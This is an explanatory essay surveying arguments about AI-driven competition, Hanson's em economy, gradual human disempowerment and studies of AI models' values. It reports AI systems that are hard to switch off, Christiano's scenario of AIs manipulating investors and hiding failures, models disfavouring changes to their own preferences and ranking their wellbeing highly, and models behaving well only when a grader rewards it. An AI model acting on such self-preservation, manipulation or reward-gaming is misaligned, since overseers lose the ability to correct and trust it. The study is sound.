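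Hendrycks expects AIs to meet the conditions for natural selection as well, and selfish ones to spread. He imagines a company that tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival that tells its own AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the first can, and can occasionally also profit by breaking the law. Similarly, a system so involved in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive is more likely to be running in five years than one that is easy to switch off. This can happen without any AI wanting to survive. It requires only that some people be careless or in a hurry, which competition between firms and between states encourages.

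He also thinks competition has already made AI harder to control. Programmers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep learning replaced such systems because it worked better, although developers often can't explain what their models are doing.

Hendrycks concludes more than his premises support. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI's intent, and says that an AI that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense. But an AI could meet that definition and still be honest, obedient and easy to switch off. Google's Chrome also spread at the expense of other browsers, mainly because people preferred it.

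He adds that billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But making a billion exact copies of a model produces no variation for selection to act on. For evolution to be that fast, the copies would have to change, and the changes would have to affect which copies spread, with hardly any human involvement.

### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to describe a society that competition of this kind would produce. He assumes that engineers learn to scan and simulate human brains, probably within a century, but don't understand how brains work. They can copy a simulated brain, which he calls an em, run it faster or slower, and make a few kinds of small adjustment, but they can't redesign it. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human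 ability when ems arrive. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% regardless.

Wages fall because copying is cheap. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can train one excellent programmer and make 999 copies. As long as an em earns more than its computer costs to run, making another is profitable, and the extra workers push wages down. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand people's ems compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all copies of one person. He compares their members to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions.

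Labour's share of income rises in this world but collapses in most of the models described earlier, because ems are workers who receive wages, while the machines in those models are capital. Biological humans earn no wages in either case.

Most ems are temporary. At the start of the working day, an em can make a copy of itself, called a spur, which ends or retires when its task is done. Spurs cut employers' costs by a factor of two or three. Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital can then begin every shift with a copy of that rested mind, without the surgeon having to sleep again.

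An em can retire cheaply by running more slowly. In Alexander's example, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, so running it a thousand times more slowly costs 10 cents a year. An em with $10 in a bond that pays 1% a year can live on the interest for as long as the bank and the data centre last, though it experiences only one week every nineteen years.

The typical working em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so a human court that deliberated for one day would keep it waiting for almost three years of its own time. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, or every month in the baseline that Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports. He bases this on how long today's factories take to produce their own weight in machines, and on earlier jumps in growth. The argument from earlier jumps is weak, since the same method gave him doubling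 times anywhere from weeks to years. Even the factory argument is hard to reconcile with Binder's estimate of about a year, which counts everything else an economy has to reproduce, such as mines and power stations.

The whole era might last only a year or two in human time, or one to two thousand years of experience for a typical em. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years. But that is only 24 doublings, so a clan that grew a tenth faster than the others would go from 1% of the economy to just 5%. Slow selection therefore can't explain most of what is distinctive about Hanson's ems, and employers' choices about whom to copy matter far more.

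### Which values survive among ems

The chapter summaries of *The Age of Em* describe a society that would feel familiar in some respects and very strange in others:

| | Among ems | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day | Low pay, and employers copy workaholics |
| Leisure, travel and variety | Less of each, but in beautiful virtual surroundings | Leisure uses computing time that earns nothing |
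| Love and sex | Couples persist, though desire may weaken | Ems don't need sex to reproduce |
| Raising children | Rare | Copying a trained adult is cheaper |
| Family | Clans take over much of its role in money, law and politics | Ems trust their own copies more than we trust relatives |
| Religion and ritual | More of both | Poorer people tend toward farmers' values |
| Political equality | Faster ems have higher status and perhaps more votes | With one vote each, a clan could win by copying itself |
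| Fear of death | Weak when a short-lived copy ends | It seems more like forgetting an afternoon |

So love, friendship, loyalty, faith, pride in work, gossip, swearing and stories survive. Equality, leisure, parenthood and the idea that each person is unique do much worse.

Hanson expects farmers' values to return because ems are poor. But in his theory, the pressures that instil those values work best on people who fear hunger, and his ems are never hungry, sick or dirty. They are poor only in that they have no money left after paying for their computers, and it is unclear why this would make anyone devout.

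His other explanation is that productive people today tend to be married and religious, so employers would copy such people. That is more plausible, though it assumes the pattern would hold in a different world. If married people work harder because they have children to support, marriage might not make an em more productive.

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans live on the margins of em society. They can't earn wages, but those who own shares or land get rich quickly, even as their fraction of total wealth shrinks. Hanson compares them to pensioners, whom we rarely kill or rob. Ems are grateful to humans but don't respect them. He advises people to own something other than their ability to work before the ems arrive, though not everyone can afford to.

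### Reviews and replies

*Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to Alexander's review of his book, quotes the review at length. Alexander liked the book but thought its ems would not stay human for long. He expected employers to remove ems' sexual desire about ten minutes after they became able to, and then to use drugs and adjustments to remove every thought unrelated to the task. He thought the result would be almost the same as what he calls an ascended economy, in which firms replace people as workers, investors and finally customers. In *Ascended Economy*, he describes economic activity drifting away from human control until the two are unrelated.

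Hanson answered that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. People notice hidden problems when their minds wander. Love and sex help people form and maintain relationships, and people who concentrate only on their task often lose out to those who are good at office politics. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to adapt them than to discard them. He added that most of the people we admire, including Alexander, are workaholics.

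This is a good answer about the first ems, but Hanson offers no long-term assurances. A reader of his reply noted that an em which did the same work with 10% less computing could take over an industry, so research into such changes would be very profitable. Human traits survive in the book largely because nobody understands brains well enough to remove them. That ignorance might not last with researchers thinking a thousand times faster than we do. In a *Book review* (2016), Bayesian Investor likewise thought that one of the book's most uncertain assumptions was that human-level intelligence would stay hard to understand.

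The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, was harsher, arguing on Econlib (2016) that the economy doubling every month is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence. In a longer Econlib critique (2016), he mocked Hanson for reassuring readers that nearly all animals, and most humans who ever lived, got by on subsistence wages. Caplan said no middle-class parent would find this comforting about a child's future. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he complained that the book gives biological humans about 2% of its space, although he thought its forecast for them was very bright.

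Caplan's main objection concerns who gets copied. He expects employers to choose the most docile and robot-like people and treat them as slaves. If so, he says in a passage quoted in *My Questions For Bryan*, "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong". Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but not very profitable, because wages would already be so low. Whether that is right depends on how low they are. If an em earned four times the cost of its hardware, an owner who paid only for the hardware would save three-quarters of the wage bill. Most of the forecasts about em society depend on who gets copied, so this objection is substantive, although Hanson says in *Caplan on Age of Em* that six of Caplan's ten criticisms are mainly about his language.

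### What language models change

The writer Calum Chace objected in 2016 that AI might arrive before emulation. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that betting on emulation first was no more dogmatic than betting on AI first. This was fair, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so a long period in which ems are the only machines able to do most human jobs now looks unlikely.

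Much of the book's economics applies to any worker that an employer can copy. AI companies train a model once and run it many times. The price of using it depends heavily on the cost of computing, and a user can start a copy for one task and close it afterwards, much like one of Hanson's spurs. A few models do a large share of AI work, as a few clans would do much of the work in Hanson's world.

The sociology applies less well to language models. Ems would love, worship and take offence because they began as people and nobody could redesign them. Language models learn from human writing and can sound like us, but their developers can retrain them, so they are closer to the easily altered minds that Alexander feared than to Hanson's ems. They also don't own what they earn, so the income goes to whoever owns the computers.

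Emulation could still matter later, perhaps because AI speeds up neuroscience. But the first ems would then enter an economy already full of cheaper machine workers, and might have trouble finding jobs.

### Selection by buyers and regulators

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AIs may evolve but argue that evolution comes in degrees, and becomes less like natural selection the more that intelligent agents direct it. Wolves became dogs under selection too, but people chose which dogs bred and preferred the gentle, obedient ones. Companies and their customers could do the same with AI. Even ruthless competition between firms might then favour docile machines, because few people would pay for an assistant that cheated them.

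In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They draw a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which AIs spread without human control. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, which makes sense, since viruses are dangerous without being intelligent. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without supervision.

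Domestication seems to describe AI's development so far better than natural selection does. But selective breeding can produce traits that breeders don't want. Dog breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Buyers also can't select for traits they can't observe. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread because it seems useful, even if it isn't, and an AI that tells its users what they want to hear may outsell one that tells them the truth. So domestication should be good at removing faults that customers notice and dislike, such as rudeness or frequent mistakes, but bad at removing flattery, hidden flaws and harm to third parties.

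It also requires people to keep selecting each new generation of AIs. If firms let AIs design, test and choose their successors, human preferences would matter only as far as those AIs took them into account.

### Patient agents

Selection acts on what agents do rather than on what they ultimately want. Suppose one group of space settlers wants only to spread, while another wants to fill the galaxy with happy people. The second group can build the same ships, launch them just as early, and wait until the race is over before it creates any happy people. Until then, both groups behave the same way, so competition favors neither. If most of a region's resources are still there after the front of settlement has passed, the second group loses very little by waiting.

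This is a strong reply to the claim that competition must destroy every value except growth. It is less convincing for people who value leisure or childhood now, since postponing these for a million years amounts to giving them up. It also works only if the goal lasts that long. Fish living in dark caves lose their eyes over many generations, and a goal that never affected anyone's behaviour could fade in the same way unless each generation checked its copies against the original. Digital minds could probably do this better than people can, although a group that skipped the checks would save a little money.

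Patience fails altogether if the race never ends or uses up everything worth having. In Hanson's model, settlers who have fallen far behind the front hurry to catch up instead of stopping to enjoy what remains, because the same selection has shaped their preferences.

### Coordination and its price

Bostrom's remedy was a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton, that could keep competition within limits. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to protect human values from competition. Hendrycks proposes better-designed motivations for AIs, limits on what they may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

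Coordination might not require much control, because small penalties accumulate just as small advantages do. If a group grows a tenth faster because it has given up art, a tax of about 9% on its returns cancels the advantage.

The harder requirement is that the tax must reach everyone, since any group that escapes it will keep growing faster. Hanson similarly argues that global rules against copying ems could keep wages up, but only with strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. An authority able to inspect every computer could prevent a race to the bottom, but it could also make its own values permanent. Someone who fears value lock-in more than value drift might reasonably prefer to risk competition.

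Assadi discusses three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. A defensive advantage could do this without concentrating power in one place. A community that nobody can conquer can ignore how productive its neighbours are, but the advantage would protect cruel communities equally well.

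If competition is sure to reshape the world when all three are absent, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as their all being absent. Someone who gave each an even chance of failing, assuming the others had already failed, would have to put the chance of that future at 12.5% or more. To dismiss the possibility, one must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist, or reject the premise that competition would otherwise be decisive. Domestication and patience are reasons to doubt that premise, so the true chance could be lower.

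## Institutions that have depended on human participation

Taxes, regulators and choosy customers can restrain competition only while governments and markets respond to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that both could slowly stop responding to them, even if every AI system followed its operators' instructions.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and governments are roughly aligned with human interests. Governments start wars and factories pollute rivers, but on the whole people have become richer, longer-lived and more numerous. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions depend on them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. For example, a mine owner who doesn't care about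 miners still has to pay them enough to turn up and keep them healthy enough to dig.

If machines do the work, people lose the influence they have because institutions need their labor, and votes and purchases may be too weak without it. This can happen without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by a careers charity, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders, which pushes its competitors to adopt AI too. If a board later tries to overrule its AI, the share price may plunge because the AI did have the better strategy.

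The premise that institutions roughly serve people's interests is debatable. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. But the argument requires only that institutions serve people to some degree and could serve them much less.

### Economy, culture and state

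People influence the economy by working and by spending. Workers can strike, resign or refuse to do something shady. Households buy about two-thirds of American output, so their purchases determine much of what firms make. If that share shrank to a few percent, households might still be much richer than today, but firms deciding what to develop next would consider their other customers first, mostly companies and governments run by machines.

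People make a culture's songs, arguments and customs, pass them on, and decide which to keep. This has limited how harmful a culture can become, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, kept them company and passed ideas to one another, an idea could spread widely while harming everyone who believed it.

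States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs troops who will fire on a crowd, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in 1989 when the army changed sides. Machines that reliably obeyed the government would not change sides. Politicians might also come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain what the law is. A government in a tense rivalry with another might then see human decision-making as slow or as a security risk.

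Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. A rich AI industry can fund election campaigns and much of what people watch. Voters fond of AI companions may support giving AIs more freedom, and looser laws then let the industry grow further.

Attempts to repair one institution can also increase people's reliance on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If the state taxes machines and pays everyone an income, for example, people are safer from the labour market but depend entirely on the state. Someone with no job and no savings would have nothing to live on if the payments stopped.

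Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, asked in an online discussion of the paper why the three areas wouldn't keep one another healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. Feedback strengthens a change in either direction, so the argument needs something to push all three the wrong way at first. The most plausible candidate is the loss of people's value as workers.

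### Christiano's two essays

Paul Christiano made much of this argument earlier, in a 2014 essay. He predicted that AI would speed up growth and lower wages, and that human wishes would no longer be almost the only purposeful force shaping the future. He considered this last effect the most speculative and the most important. His example was PepsiCo, which today can't pursue a goal that no human shares, because it consists of people and the law makes it serve other people. An automated company might not be limited in this way. Human managers would also have too much to oversee, since seven billion people managing the equivalent of seven trillion workers would have a thousand each.

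*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people might lose influence without noticing. Trial and error works well for goals that we can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets better at achieving measurable goals faster than it does at achieving others. In this scenario, police forces learn to reduce reported crime, eventually by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect. Some people sense that something has gone wrong, but others are getting richer, and educated people sincerely disagree about whether there is a problem.

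Christiano wrote about what would happen if developers failed to make AIs that try to do what their operators want, though he said in the comments that he expected developers to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. The second half of his essay, on AIs that seek influence for themselves, is closer to the takeover view. Kulveit and colleagues go further than Christiano, because they think people could lose control even if developers succeeded in making AIs that try to do what their operators want.

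### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, concentrate on money and compare AI with oil. The economist Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse in the long run, an idea that the economist Paul Krugman describes as familiar but controversial. Drago and Laine think that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the position of whoever is in charge. Machines that replace workers would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

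A made-up example shows how this could happen. A government collects 100 in taxes, 12 from company profits and 88 from people's pay and spending. (Drago and Laine put the share from companies at 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022.) AI then takes over most work. Taxes from people fall by three-quarters, to 22, while taxes on booming AI companies bring in 200. The government's revenue has more than doubled, to 222, but only a tenth of it comes from people.

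Schools are an early test. Before machine intelligence, educating a child costs $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000. If the government takes 35% of that in tax, it gets back $210,000. Afterwards, the same education raises earnings by only $150,000 and brings in about $50,000 in tax, so the government no longer recovers the cost, although it can afford schools more easily than ever.

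Protest also loses some of its force. A general strike that stopped half of people's pay and spending would once have cost the government 44% of its revenue, but would now cost it 5%. A threat by the AI companies to move abroad would put 90% of revenue at risk, so even well-meaning ministers could start to put the companies' concerns ahead of the public's.

People who lost their jobs would still have the vote, so a party that promised to spend the new money on the public should win easily. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent. They do little paid work and armies don't recruit them, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Workers also support them because they expect to become pensioners themselves. A permanently jobless majority would have no such allies, but it would have most of the votes. In a democracy, the curse would therefore do its worst damage only if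 votes stopped counting or voters could no longer tell what was in their interest.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, described in an interview with Rob Wiblin how votes might stop counting. If everyone lives on a payment from the state, people can get more only by persuading the government, and one group's gain may be another's loss. Millions of people with free time and AI assistants then campaign, sue and block roads. A state that still needed these people's work would have to tolerate much of this, but one that didn't might restrict their freedom, and might compete better with other countries as a result. Duvenaud concedes that the fight need not be zero-sum, because people could campaign together for a larger payment.

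### Evidence from oil states

Countries that live on oil revenue come closest to testing the argument, and their people fare very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, had one ruler for decades, and later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

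Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, bought support with schools and clinics. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones, and they point out that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the fear passes. Oman also shows that people can become much healthier and better off without gaining the power to replace their ruler.

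Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy, and the evidence doesn't justify treating the harm as a general law. Most published studies find that oil does harm democracy, but a substantial number of careful ones find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions, and a few find that it helps. The harm may have begun only with the price rises of the 1970s. Oil countries also differ from others in religion, region and colonial history, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money.

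Norway is the most hopeful case. It has saved over $1.7 trillion of oil money, more than $300,000 per person, and remains one of the world's healthiest democracies. When it found oil, it already had decades of stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

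Drago and Laine regard Norway as hard to copy. But the countries leading in AI, apart from China, are mostly established democracies, so the Norwegian precedent may apply to them better than the African or Arabian ones do. Norway is still an incomplete test, because its government, like that of every democracy so far, has needed its citizens' work. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, police and army.

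### Mass armies and the vote

Duvenaud similarly argues that democracy spread more through competition than through moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their people and gave them political rights had better armies and more productive economies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted rights while bargaining for the soldiers and taxes they needed for war.

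Some countries extended the vote while they were conscripting soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. Other cases fit this pattern badly. Tsarist Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no national parliament until 1906. The United States drafted Black men in both world wars while Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though no army had sought to recruit them.

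It matters more whether rights last once the need for soldiers has gone. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a stable democracy since. Britain, France and the United States ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone. These cases are fairly strong evidence that rights can outlive the military need that helped to create them, at least for several decades. But all these countries still needed their people as workers, and machine intelligence would remove both needs at once.

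### Whether well-aligned AIs would prevent it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson objects that the danger mostly disappears if AIs are honest and loyal. People would own the machines and could have AIs invest for them. They would remain the audience for culture, and would avoid copying those who were visibly harmed by addictive content. Everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. Truthful advisers would warn the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on a way to stop it.

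Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to machines is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that had our goals and was better at achieving them could increase our effective control over events.

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on whom the AIs are loyal to. Britain's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. Similarly, a government department's AIs would probably be loyal to the department. If a state's AIs served the state as an institution, its leaders might end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which the rest of the state would resist.

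A reader objected to the comparison with kings. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way peacefully partly because they remembered this. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. The reader thought persuasion was a better parallel, since aristocrats read Voltaire and some came to agree with him. But the aristocrats had no writer as witty as Voltaire on their side. AI could write brilliantly for every side, so people might still hear a good case for keeping control even if supporters of that case paid for just 1% of what AI produced.

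Citizens' own AIs might not be strong enough to protect them. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves and to deny the public any AI able to organise an effective protest. People might also choose AIs that advise them badly. Trying to make the best case for the paper, Davidson imagines about twenty competing AI companies. Their customers prefer flattering AIs that play down the danger, and they take warnings from more truthful AIs as attacks on their status. He found this version of the argument more convincing than he had expected.

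Aligning AIs to be honest and loyal would help, but it would mainly protect the people those AIs work for, because an AI can be completely honest with its operator and still leave everyone else worse off.

### Whether voters would act in time

Gradual change gives people time to respond. Davidson thinks this is a reason to work on sudden dangers first, since we will understand the slow ones much better once they begin, and will have better AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, more broadly criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. They describe a society sliding toward disaster "without meaningful opposition", although new technologies have usually provoked opposition, which has often changed how people used them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of powerful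 AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

This criticism seems right for any forecast in which nobody resists. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and in Duvenaud's scenario unrest gives governments a motive to restrict people's freedom. Duvenaud also expects politicians to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals.

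People might also have to respond quickly. At 30% growth a year, an economy nearly triples between elections held four years apart. Christiano noted that the time people have to change course might look very brief to an outsider. If growth stays near 3%, voters will have decades to notice and respond, so the argument for gradual disempowerment is stronger when growth is fast, despite the word "gradual".

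### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He can imagine all of humanity losing power even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AIs took over. Anyone who refused, including out of concern for the longer term, would fall behind those who accepted. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

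Leaders do sometimes act this way, but Davidson's argument is stronger. Enormously powerful people with good advice and a strong interest in keeping their power are the least likely to lose it by accident. The argument that people would lose their influence is much more persuasive for the other eight billion. Whether a few hundred owners or the machines themselves ended up in charge might make little difference to the average person's influence, though the owners, being human, might share some of other people's values. Who ended up in charge still matters a good deal for policy, because better-behaved AI would not limit the owners' power.

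### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively, and encouraging customs that favour human choice. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests. They call for research on how to keep a whole society of people and AIs aligned with human interests, since aligning each AI separately might not be enough.

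Oversight rules are the easiest of these to write and probably the easiest to reduce to a formality. An official who has ten seconds to approve each of an AI's decisions cannot oversee them. If the AI makes better decisions than people, the rule will also put the countries and firms that follow it at a disadvantage. AI delegates look more promising because people would not have to keep up with machines unaided. But citizens would need a legal right to capable delegates, and governments would have to grant it while they still had reason to listen to citizens.

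Drago and Laine propose strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps ordinary people productive, the two methods that have worked against the resource curse. Duvenaud mentions Workshop Labs, a project that would let people create and own digital copies of their expertise. This could keep some workers valuable for longer, but only until general AI systems matched the copies' expertise. Duvenaud would also like societies to treat the written principles that guide AI systems as seriously as national constitutions.

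Norway's experience suggests that it is much easier to secure a public share of AI profits, or a citizen's right to an independent AI adviser, before the money arrives than after a few companies have become the government's main source of revenue.

### Attempts to model and measure the process

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic way to regain it. This excludes ordinary delegation, such as letting a pilot fly the plane, because passengers can choose another airline. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how losing influence could lead to losing the ability to regain it. In this model, people hand over decisions because machines are faster, then lose their own skills and eventually become unable to take the decisions back.

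*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form one. If AI systems in effect controlled three of the votes, they could settle every decision, even with people holding the other two. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track how many humans their decisive coalitions contain and test whether they could return to human decision-making. A benefits agency could run such a test by regularly having its staff handle a day's claims without AI.

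Other projects measure how much people use AI. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators for the economy, culture and government, and Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that heavy use need not mean lost influence. A programmer whose AI writes all the code may have more control over the result than before. Interviews with users could help distinguish heavy use from lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this distinction in individual conversations with an AI assistant, but a conversation can't show whether a parliament or a market still responds to people.

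Measuring the loss of human control may be most urgent in armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders could lose control in steps too small to notice, and says that researchers still need a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems.

The source of a government's revenue is a cruder measure, but most rich countries already publish it. Drago and Laine suggest watching for company taxes to rise from about a tenth of revenue toward the share that oil states get from oil, which is about three-quarters in Saudi Arabia. Such a rise would show that a government no longer depended on its people's earnings, possibly years before it began to neglect them. But the same rise would appear in a country that went on to manage its new wealth as well as Norway has.

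## What tests on AI systems and their users show

If machines end up making most decisions, the future will depend heavily on the values that guide them and on whether using them has changed people's values. Hanson expects AIs to inherit most of their values from humans, and tests on current models partly support this. Models trained on human writing express recognisably human values, but further training can teach them to behave well only when they expect a grader to reward it. AI can shift its users' opinions for a month or more, but the experiments are too short to show whether it changes their deeper values.

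### The values that models express

The main reason to expect human values in language models is that they first learn to predict human writing, though that writing also teaches them about cruelty and fraud. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, contrasts this training with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that spread their genes, but animals had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not come to want it. A language model already has concepts such as goodness when its developers begin to shape its behaviour, so those concepts can become part of what it aims at. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, and he treats this outcome as a possibility that the evidence so far supports.

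In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked at which values appear in practice. They sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. They had Claude models label the values in each conversation. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

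This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Every value in two standard psychological lists of human values had some counterpart among them. Claude mostly supported its users' values and often repeated them, so when people stressed authenticity, Claude tended to stress it too. It strongly resisted users' values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when people asked for something that Anthropic's rules forbid.

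These are human values, but mainly those of a good employee. A hotel receptionist also expresses helpfulness and professionalism, which tells us little about what she would do if she owned the hotel. Huang and colleagues define a value by what appears in a response and make no claim about what lies behind it. Their results describe how one company's training turned out in 2025, and a developer with other aims could train for other values.

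### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked what models would choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of these events, repeatedly and in both orders, and then fitted a score to each event so that

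probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an event's average score, σ² is the score's variance, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives 50% when the two averages are equal. Scores like these can't describe a model that chooses tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea.

More capable models made choices that fitted the scores better, and the largest models had a less than 1% chance of preferring in a circle, such as A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores of more capable models were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues think comes from training on overlapping text. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

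Some of the preferences look human. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the value of a delayed payment fell steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grew, as it tends to for people. Other preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models gave lower scores to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. If later systems acted on the second preference, they would push toward value lock-in.

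The exchange rates between lives deserve the most doubt. They come from fitting a curve, score = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, to the scores for *N* lives in each country and finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' scores are equal. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the two countries' values of *b*. When a model's scores for ten lives and a hundred barely differ, *a* is very small, so even a slight preference for one country produces an enormous ratio. The models also had to answer "A" or "B" and could not answer that all lives count equally.

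Other work suggests that such preferences can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the cultural values that leading models seem to hold and found that these values changed a great deal with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over different orders and wordings, but an average can look consistent even if the model's answers in any particular situation are erratic.

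For much later systems, the trend matters more than any particular ranking. If it continues, future models will have more consistent preferences, and models from different companies will have more similar ones. Retraining could change those preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including on questions not used in the training. However, all of this evidence comes from models choosing between sentences, and the choices had no consequences.

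### Models that try to please their grader

After learning from text, most models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers do this on a very large scale. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks to train its model Beam, and Beam's abilities were still improving as the company used more computing power.

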